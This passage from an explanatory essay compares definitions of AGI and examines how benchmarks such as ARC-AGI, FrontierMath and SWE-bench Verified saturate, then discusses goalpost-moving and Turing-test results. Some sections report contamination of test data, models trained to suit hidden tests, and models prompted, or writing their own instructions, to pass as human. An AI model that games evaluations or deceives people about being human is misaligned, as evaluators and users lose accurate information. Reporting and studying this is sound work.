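| **Level** | Better | At least the median | At least equal in every domain | Better than half the sample in every faculty | At least equal, with no weak points found |
| **Learning** | Not mentioned | New skills | New information, kept over time | New knowledge and skills, kept over time | Whatever people typically learn |
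| **Autonomy** | High | Separate scale | Not required | Not required | An agent, degree not stated |
| **Cost** | Not mentioned | Not included | Not included | Not included | Not mentioned |
| **Physical action** | Not stated | Not required | Excluded | Motor control included | Not required |

None of the five definitions limits cost. A machine that did a bookkeeper's job perfectly for $5,000 an hour would get full credit for it under all of them, though no company would use it. Some surveys of AI researchers do include cost. Their questions are about "high-level machine intelligence", which Aguilera Briones describes as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

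People can easily combine the lenient parts of two definitions by accident. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This claim uses the same comparison person as Hendrycks and colleagues, but it requires only "many" tasks, while they require all ten domains. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that only a definition based on task performance could support the claim. The psychological definition and Chollet's, which measures how efficiently a system learns, did not support it, and the economic one was undecided without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, so another judge might disagree about individual cases.

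### Which humans set the standard?

Most English-speaking adults can't translate a contract from Portuguese into English, so a machine that produces a rough translation already beats the typical person. The median professional translator sets a much higher standard, and the best legal translator in the world sets one higher still. A translation agency can also handle dozens of other languages and have a second person check every page. The same machine could pass the first two comparisons and fail the others.

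Todd prefers skilled workers as the standard, because employers don't fill jobs with people picked at random. By contrast, the online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that people are the standard examples of general intelligence, so a definition that most of them fail must be measuring something else. Todd's choice is better for predicting AI's economic effects, but the essay is more convincing about what "general intelligence" means. Its objection applies even to standards that sound modest.

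A machine above the human median in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties would be more well-rounded than the great majority of people. At most half of the human sample can be above the median in all ten, since half are below it in any one faculty. If the ten were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, which raises the number. If scores were normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be 1 person in 11.

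*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay Keep the Future Human, sets the highest standard. It reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can also learn new skills. No person has ever had such an intelligence, and the chapter compares it to a large group of top experts combined. It avoids the term "human level" because people differ too much for there to be a single human level, and because a machine's strengths won't match ours.

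An organisation is a somewhat different standard from a group of experts. No individual designs an airliner, so a machine that designs one can only be compared with a company, including its meetings, records and division of labour. Much of the most valuable work in an economy is like this, but the word "humans" in OpenAI's charter doesn't specify whether the machine has to outperform a worker or the whole firm.

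A comparison with humans also depends on which tools the humans have. One reader of Todd's essay pointed out that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with mathematical software. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the machine, while Morris and colleagues would decide which tools to allow case by case. They suggest comparing a self-driving car with a human driver whose car has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

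### Average or weakest ability

Once testers have ten scores, they have to choose how to combine them. Suppose one system scores 100% in eight domains and zero in the other two, while a second scores 80% in all ten. Both average 80%, but only the second meets a requirement of at least 70% in every domain.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this themselves. A system could score 90% overall with nothing for long-term memory storage, and it would suffer from what they call "amnesia". They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes how the total is calculated, using a family of averages:

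M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Each s is a domain score between 0 and 1, n is the number of domains, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of the product of the scores. A single zero then makes the result zero. As p falls without limit, only the lowest score counts. The system with eight perfect scores and two zeros gets 80% from the ordinary average and 0% from the geometric mean, while the one with 80% everywhere gets 80% from both.

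Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (a point above Hendrycks and colleagues' total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. Versions of the model scored about 10% and 18% on that test. But two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing, and GPT-5's score on an easier puzzle test would have been close to a different percentage.

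A more serious problem with the zeros is that the score depends heavily on what replaces them. Fourati replaces each zero with one in a million, a value meant to be negligible, so that the zeros don't wipe out the result. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% with this replacement but would be about 31% with one in a thousand, even though both replacements describe the model's memory as practically nothing.

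Fourati is right that an average can hide a disabling weakness, but the choice of average makes no difference at Hendrycks and colleagues' threshold of 100%, which a system can reach only by scoring 100% in every domain. The choice affects how to describe systems that fall short, and it becomes important if someone wants to announce AGI at 90%. The definition of Competent AGI leaves a similar question open because it requires "most" tasks without saying how many. The system with two zeros might pass at a threshold of three-quarters of all tasks, but not at nine-tenths.

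### An office worker who forgets everything overnight

Imagine a system that does most paid office work without supervision and better than the median professional. It drafts contracts, closes the monthly accounts and deals with customers. If someone explains a new procedure in the morning, the system follows it all day but has forgotten it by the next morning, and someone has to explain it again.

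This system could be AGI under the wording of OpenAI's charter, which doesn't mention learning. Whether it qualifies depends on whether office work makes up most economically valuable work, and on whether beating the median professional is enough. Todd's version is harder to satisfy, because an employer might well prefer a slower person who gets to know the clients over a faster machine that doesn't remember them from one day to the next.

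It is unclear whether the system qualifies as Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality, but they don't say how long a skill has to last. If a day is enough, the system may qualify.

For Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that can't store long-term memories is not AGI, since it loses all ten points for that ability and can't score above 90%. Making up for the gap with very long inputs or a searchable archive wouldn't change their answer, because they consider these "capability contortions" that hide the missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would also say the system falls short, because ordinary adults remember what they learned yesterday. But they judge what a system can do, not how it does it, so a file of notes that worked as well as memory could change their answer, provided the notes count as part of the system.

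The system is not a minimal AGI either, because it can't remember yesterday and nearly everyone can. Legg's testers would find this weakness in two days rather than months. But the essay against definitions that exclude most people includes a category called "weak AGI", which requires human-level reasoning but not long-term memory, and the system could belong there.

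## What happens to a benchmark once AI systems pass it?

Current models have few published scores under the definitions above, so arguments about progress towards AGI mostly rely on benchmarks. Most benchmarks are useful only briefly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026, and by September another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored near the maximum. When scores get that high, researchers usually stop using the benchmark to compare the best systems, and somebody builds a harder one.

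### How a benchmark stops measuring

The usual problem is saturation, when scores cluster near the maximum. If one system answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 60, the second is almost certainly better. But if they answer 97 and 98, a lucky guess could explain the difference.

Mistakes in the test also start to matter more than mistakes by the systems. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 30 of them, so that a system that answered every question correctly would score 97%. The faulty questions account for about 30 of the 400 failures of a system that scores 60%, but they may account for 30 of the 40 failures of a system that scores 96%.

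A benchmark can be retired well before AI systems score 100%. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real software bugs. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI therefore audited tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of these had automatic checks that rejected working solutions. One task's description mentioned a single bug in a mathematics library, but its checks also covered two others. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 16% of the whole set, so even a perfect programmer might score only around 84%. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026.

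Faulty questions are hard to tell from difficult ones early on because good systems fail both. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that FutureHouse's experts found problems with about 29% of those questions.

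Benchmarks can also suffer from contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, including public benchmarks and discussions of them. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from public code, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human-written fix for some of them.

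Developers can also optimise for a test without seeing its questions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a simple method in which a model invents new tasks of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and developers train the model on the reasoning that worked. They can repeat this for millions of tasks, until the model has practised something close to anything the hidden test might contain. The model then has real skill at that kind of task, but Chollet's objection to judging intelligence by skill alone applies.

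### Broken tests and lost interest

People also drop tests that still measure an ability well, because they no longer care much about that ability. Matches between chess programs still show which one is stronger, but few people since Deep Blue have treated chess as a sign of general intelligence. Some call this change moving the goalposts, and others call it correcting a mistake.

A benchmark's replacement usually shows why the benchmark was retired. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, so it evidently still cared about programming and had lost faith only in the old measurement. If the replacement tests a different ability, people have probably changed their minds about what matters. Both can happen at once, as they did with ARC-AGI.

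### How long do benchmarks last?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks, many of them from the reports that major developers publish with their models. They call a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably tell the top models apart and the scores are close to the highest that seem achievable. To measure this, they took the top five scores on each benchmark and calculated:

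S = exp(−(d ÷ e)²)

Here d is the gap between the first and fifth scores, and e is the standard error of that gap, roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. S is close to 1 when the gap could easily be due to chance and close to 0 when the models clearly differ. For example, if the first model scores 97% on a 400-question test and the fifth scores 95%, S is about 0.90. If the fifth model scored 80% instead, S would be about 0.05.

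Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9. Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were highly saturated, but even among those released within the past two years, 42.9% were. The difference was not statistically significant, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when they analysed all the factors together.

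The other consistent predictor was size, and larger tests were less saturated. But the formula partly produces this result, because the standard error shrinks as the number of questions grows. The same scores of 97% and 95% would give an S of 0.59 on a test of 10,000 questions.

Some common safeguards made no visible difference. Benchmarks that required free-form answers saturated about as often as those with multiple-choice questions. Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to help either, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be sure. But benchmarks written by experts saturated less often than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

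The figure of 29 also warrants caution because the formula uses the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a test that every model passes from one that every model fails. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on its 55 semi-private environments. The formula gives 0.98 for those scores, even though they are all near zero. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

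People who build benchmarks say they don't last long. In the early years of deep learning, image benchmarks such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were useful for years. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), benchmarks now stay useful for months, and the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new one. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast by Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds and runs benchmarks, the host estimates that most last months and very good ones a year or two. GPQA, a set of science questions that experts wrote and checked at considerable expense, was one of the good ones. It came out in late 2023 and lasted about two years. By contrast, models could already do many of the early tasks in MirrorCode, a programming benchmark built by Epoch's Tom Adamczewski, before it was released.

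### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules rely on basic ideas, such as objects and symmetry, that people understand without special education. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old tasks helps little. People need about 30 seconds per task.

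Machines did much worse. The winning program in a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written steps. Language models that answered straight away did badly, however large they became. In 2024, contestants reached 53.5%, partly by retraining a network on each puzzle's examples before it answered. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3 made a breakthrough on the benchmark. It was one of the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that now runs the series, considers ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark to have pinpointed the shift to reasoning models.

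ARC-AGI-2 followed on 24 March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with several steps, or symbols whose meaning the test taker had to infer. People needed about five minutes per task. In eWeek's report on the launch, Claude 3.7 scored 0.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3%. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, and a system that used Gemini 3 Pro to check and revise its own answers reached 54%, at about $30 per task.

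ARC Prize suspected that part of this rise came from practice on similar tasks. ARC's data files store colours as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or its colours. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden tasks. In its review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) said it couldn't tell whether the practice was deliberate or how much it had helped.

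ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. An agent gets no instructions, so it has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan its moves. Only 25 of the games are public, and ARC Prize made the hidden ones harder and deliberately different from them. The new version therefore repaired the measurement by making practice less useful, and it also tested exploration, which the earlier versions hadn't.

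The scoring rewards learning in few moves. For each level that an agent completes, its score is:

(human moves ÷ agent's moves)²

If people need 10 moves and the agent takes 20, it scores 25% for that level. If it takes 50, it scores 4%, and beyond that the testers stop the run. An agent could therefore complete every level and still score only 4%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer moves than people.

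ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives people a score of 100% and leading AI 0.26%. The 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. It doesn't mean that a typical person could complete every game. The human move count is the median for people who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

Even so, the early AI failures were real. ARC Prize's staff reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and by Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models often noticed what a button did without working out how the whole game worked. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, kept the theory, and got stuck on the second level.

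About five months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness. With the higher-scoring harness, it needed fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even once they could win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result a major milestone but doesn't call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life.

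ARC Prize had said at the launch that passing the benchmark would not prove AGI. It aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which the paper *ARC-AGI-3* calls "definitionally a moving target". Chollet's test is whether anyone can still create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". When that becomes impossible, he says, AGI will be here. On this view, no single version of the benchmark could be the test for AGI.

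That gives the series a principled end point, though designers might also fail because they had run out of ideas. The topics ARC Prize is considering for its next benchmarks fit the test less well. They include open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and then uses the improvement to improve further. Neither is easy for ordinary people, so although a benchmark for them could be very useful, failing it would not show that a machine is less capable than an ordinary person.

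### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 because older mathematics benchmarks no longer separated the best models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write new, unpublished problems in three tiers, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. Reasoning models soon made progress, so on 11 July 2025 Epoch added a fourth tier of 50 problems. For these, professors and postdoctoral researchers typically spent weeks on a small piece of research, then turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the fourth-tier problems for decades.

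The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at launch was about 5%. Later that year GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, and in 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol reached 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%. Epoch declared the tier saturated in September 2026. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, the QbitAI journalist henry (2026) explains that Epoch was counting all models' attempts together. Astra had solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, so at least one AI had now solved each problem. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

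OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems, so that access might explain its models' high scores. When GPT-5 Pro set its record, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and five of them were among the withheld 20, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Access therefore can't explain most of that result, though eight problems is a small sample.

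Errors in the problems are a bigger complication. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and assumed 10% to be safe. After OpenAI reported more mistakes than expected, Epoch used AI models to look for suspect problems and had mathematicians check them. The June 2026 version addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 12 problems in that tier and removed 7, leaving 43.

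Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. So the faulty version could still show which model was better, but its percentages were too low. If the answer key was wrong for all 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original 50. The rise from 5% to 97.6% therefore compares scores on two slightly different tests. Most of it must still be real progress, because errors in the answer key could have lowered the score by at most 38 points.

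### What a passed benchmark is still good for

A high score on a valid test remains evidence that a system can do that kind of task. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news if it means models have mastered the skill. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, thinks a benchmark is useful even if models pass it on the day of its release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. An old benchmark can also still distinguish between small or cheap models that haven't reached its ceiling.

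Once AI systems pass a benchmark, it no longer shows the upper limit of their abilities. When a model fails most of a test, people have some evidence of what it can't do, and AI developers have used such evidence to argue that their models were not yet dangerously capable. A score of 99% doesn't provide this evidence, because the model might be barely good enough for the test or far beyond it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes the problem in early 2026, when the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks that the research group METR used to measure the length of jobs AI can complete.

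Passing a flawed test can be worse than having no test. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study of 60 benchmarks, warns that passing one gives people false confidence that a question about AI's abilities has been settled. It also warns that government rules naming particular benchmarks may go out of date faster than officials can revise them.

### Why long-run progress is hard to read

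Because each benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, a graph of scores over the years rises to the top, drops to nearly zero when a new test arrives, and rises again. Scores drop because designers deliberately choose tasks that current systems fail, not because AI has become worse. A launch score of 0.26% therefore partly measures how well the designers chose those tasks, and it can't be read as the share of the distance to AGI that AI has covered.

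GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics show how misleading a single percentage can be. It scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and, in the same month, 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, a new benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. The other four models in the first round scored zero. For each problem, a system has $300 worth of computation to produce a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five problems instead of two, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 3% therefore depends on the budget and on skill at writing formal proofs, as well as on mathematical ability.

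One way to connect old and new tests is to put many benchmarks on a common scale, using models that have taken several of them, much as two chess players who have never met can be compared through opponents they have both played. On one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Astra has 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 has 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 162. Scores on such an index can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate, but the points have no everyday meaning, and a single number hides how uneven a model's abilities are. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software version.

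## Is dropping a passed test moving the goalposts or correcting a mistake?

Saturation is a good technical reason to stop using a benchmark, but it doesn't explain why people also change their minds about what the benchmark measured. A common complaint is that people treat an ability as a sign of intelligence only until machines have it, then find a reason to discount it.

### The AI effect

People usually call this tendency the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" of AI research. Once a program worked, as programs for reading printed text eventually did, people saw it as ordinary software, and only unsolved problems still counted as AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that once people understand how a machine does something, they dismiss it as just computation.

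Chess is the standard example of a dropped test. Many people regarded strong chess as a sign of thought until Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Critics then pointed out that the machine had won by brute force, examining enormous numbers of positions, and chess lost most of its importance in debates about machine intelligence. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the writer's friend argues that AI already has humanlike intelligence, since most people in 1995 would have said so if they had seen today's systems.

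The friend may well be right about what people in 1995 would have said. But they had only ever had fluent conversations with other people, so they had little reason to ask whether something that wasn't a person could hold one.

Brooks's observation describes a bad reason for changing one's mind. If understanding a process showed that it wasn't intelligent, a full explanation of the brain would show that people aren't intelligent.

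### An experiment with robots and trees

Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether news about AI changes what people consider essential to being human. They listed 20 human traits, including ten they thought people share with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten they thought distinctively human, such as humour, morality and love. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on each trait. They rated humans higher on all 20, slightly on the shared traits and by a lot on the distinctive ones.

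In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article, half of them about an AI revolution and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential various traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave distinctively human traits higher ratings. Santoro and Monin ran four such experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, all before ChatGPT made language models famous. In one of them, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

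However, the participants did not downgrade the shared traits, although Santoro and Monin had predicted that they would. People who had just read about AI considered logic as essential as the others did. McCorduck and Brooks had described people devaluing what machines could do, but these participants only gave more weight to what machines lacked. The question was also about being human, and someone can consider love essential to being human without requiring it of an intelligent machine. So the experiments are good evidence that news about AI draws people's attention to the remaining differences, but weak evidence that people stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

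Even clear proof of bias wouldn't settle whether a particular test should be dropped, because people can have a self-serving motive for believing something true.

### The argument that passing was never enough

Someone who drops a test after a machine passes it can defend the decision with a more general version of Chollet's argument about chess:

1. People who do well at the task nearly always have broad general ability.
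2. That is why the task seemed a good test of general ability.
3. A machine can do the task by a method that doesn't require general ability.
4. So a machine's success at the task doesn't prove that it has general ability.

The first premise is about people and stays true whatever machines do. The second is about history, and it fits some tests better than others, since people may also have admired chess for its own sake. Most of the disagreement is over the third, which needs separate evidence for each task.

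Deep Blue showed that a program could excel at chess without being generally intelligent. Nobody could be sure of this before 1997. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist whom Scientific American cites for the complaint about moving goalposts, had himself predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent and able to do much else. His guess was reasonable but wrong. Chess was therefore dropped as a test because of a discovery about chess.

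A machine may be generally intelligent even if passing the test doesn't prove it. To show that Deep Blue wasn't generally intelligent, critics also had to point out that it could only play chess. That argument doesn't work against a language model that also translates, writes programs and explains tax law, so its critics have to find other gaps.

A test that can't prove general intelligence can still provide evidence of it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a machine is generally intelligent. If general machines pass a test nine times in ten and narrow ones pass it one time in ten, a pass should raise your estimate to 50%. If engineers then learn to build narrow machines that pass eight times in ten, a pass should raise your estimate from 10% to only about 11%. The test has lost nearly all its value as evidence, even though its questions and pass mark are the same.

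### When no result would count

A sceptic can use the same argument to dismiss any evidence. Whenever a machine masters a task, the sceptic can suggest that it used a method that doesn't require general ability, without saying what the method is. Dismissing a success as "just computation" is the extreme case, because everything a computer does is computation. Monin often heard that AI's latest success was only mimicry and pattern matching, and he objects that people also learn by imitation.

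The objection is much stronger when the critic can name something that the machine can't do but that people who pass the test can. It is also more credible when the critic raised it before the machine succeeded, as the cognitive scientist and generative AI critic Gary Marcus did. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he argues that models excel at mathematics because software can check the answers and generate unlimited correct examples for training, whereas nobody can check a military strategy that way. He had been saying this since at least January 2025, well before GPT-6 Astra's results. His explanation can also be tested, because if it is right, models will do worse wherever answers are hard to check.

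Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, made a less testable challenge. He told Information Age that he expected people to find trivial tasks that Astra gets wrong and an eight-year-old can do, and he offered to eat his hat if they didn't. One good example would prove him right, but even a year of fruitless searching wouldn't prove him wrong. Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI is much the same challenge, but a machine could pass it because teams look for weaknesses for a limited period of months.

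### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. Turing didn't regard success as necessary for thinking, because a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose. He predicted that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He also expected that people would by then talk of machines thinking without being contradicted.

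The first prediction came true about 25 years late, while the second still hasn't. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran two randomised trials, one with students and one with people recruited online. Each interrogator talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the model GPT-4.5 had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. The real person was their choice in only 27% of those conversations. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives the other results:

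| Machine | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

A perfect imitation would score 50%, because the interrogators could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so the interrogators noticed a real difference between it and the people but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Even without a persona, both newer models met Turing's prediction, since interrogators identified them correctly less than 70% of the time.

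Scientific American notes that GPT-4.5's success barely made the news. The scores in the table are a good reason not to treat that success as proof of general intelligence. ELIZA, which follows simple hand-written rules, did slightly better than GPT-4o, a vastly more capable model. GPT-4.5's score also doubled with a persona, although the model itself hadn't changed. The test therefore can't be measuring general ability very well. Benjamin Bergen now thinks it increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

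Bergen's other reason is less convincing. He points out that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and doubts that this is the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. But Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect answers would reveal that it was a machine. In his sample conversation, the answer to an addition problem is off by 100.

Bergen also suggested that the models could act human but perhaps couldn't work out how to do so on their own, since the researchers had to write the persona. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write the instructions itself. It recommended short answers, incomplete sentences, occasional forgetfulness and no lists. The researchers added only a rule that each answer should be about as long as the human's. They ran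 the test in Finnish, which they expected to be harder because models are trained on much less of it, especially everyday spoken Finnish. They preregistered their prediction that the model would fail.

It passed, with 17 judges choosing correctly at the end, 16 choosing wrongly and 3 undecided. The 36 games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Many judges had relied on a mistaken idea of what AI can do. In 23 rounds a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and only 2 of those judgments were correct.

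With so few judges, though, "passed" means only that the researchers couldn't show that the judges did better than chance. Within the usual margin of error, the judges' true accuracy could be about two-thirds. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the outcome depends on the judges as well as the machine, and they propose using the test to study whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. In an earlier trial among rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't describe fear convincingly.

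Whether discounting the Turing test moves the goalposts depends on what the person discounting it believed before. The philosophers John Searle, in 1980, and Ned Block, in 1981, argued that a machine could imitate conversation without understanding it. Anyone who agreed with them then can consistently say the same about GPT-4.5. Someone who called the test decisive in 2015 and worthless in 2025 has changed position and should explain why. The results for ELIZA and the personas would be a reasonable explanation. Complaints about moving goalposts often treat the views of different people over several decades as one person's changing position.

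### Have the goalposts moved closer?

Sceptics make the opposite accusation, that people lower the standard so they can announce success. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus says he has kept the same standard since May 2023, when Goertzel and Legg approved it: flexible, general intelligence at least about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He accuses others of using economic standards instead, fitting the definition to whatever current systems do, or giving no definition.

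His main economic example, OpenAI's charter, doesn't support the accusation, because it dates from 2018, five years before the definition it supposedly watered down. Gubrud's 1997 definition was also already about work. Marcus has a better objection to work-based definitions, which is the same as the argument about chess. Separate specialised programs could take over every job one at a time without any of them being general.

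Marcus is more persuasive against Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in October 2023 that AGI had in effect arrived. They wrote that leading models could competently do almost any information task that people can pose in ordinary language and score. Marcus replied that the models of the time still invented facts when writing biographies and made illegal chess moves.

Jensen Huang's statements come closest to a documented case of a standard disappearing. In March 2026 the Nvidia chief told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company, and said it had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that his September announcement didn't mention that benchmark. Nobody had shown that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could build such a company. Greg Brockman was more careful, calling AGI's arrival his personal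 belief and leaving it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, think that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial interests of those trying to build it.

A standard can also be low from the start. The consultancy Forrester published its criteria for AGI in August 2025, and 13 months later its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* announced that Astra met them. The firm didn't change its definition to fit the result, but the first of its four stages of AGI requires a system only to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision", which many people would call narrow AI. Forrester also concedes that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends.

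### Writing the criteria down first

Forrester's example shows that committing to a standard in advance prevents people from changing it after seeing the result, but can't make a poor standard good.

ARC Prize made a more modest commitment when it launched ARC-AGI-3, saying that passing would not prove AGI. It could therefore decline to call Astra AGI without changing its position. It does think that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so it treats success there as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. This position is consistent and makes failure informative, but it leaves open which result would be enough. For that, ARC Prize relies on Chollet's end point, the day when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

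In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage came close to naming a result that would be sufficient for AGI. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected rapid progress. On 30 December 2024, he and Marcus agreed on ten tasks and a bet. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. Both agreed that eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

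| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

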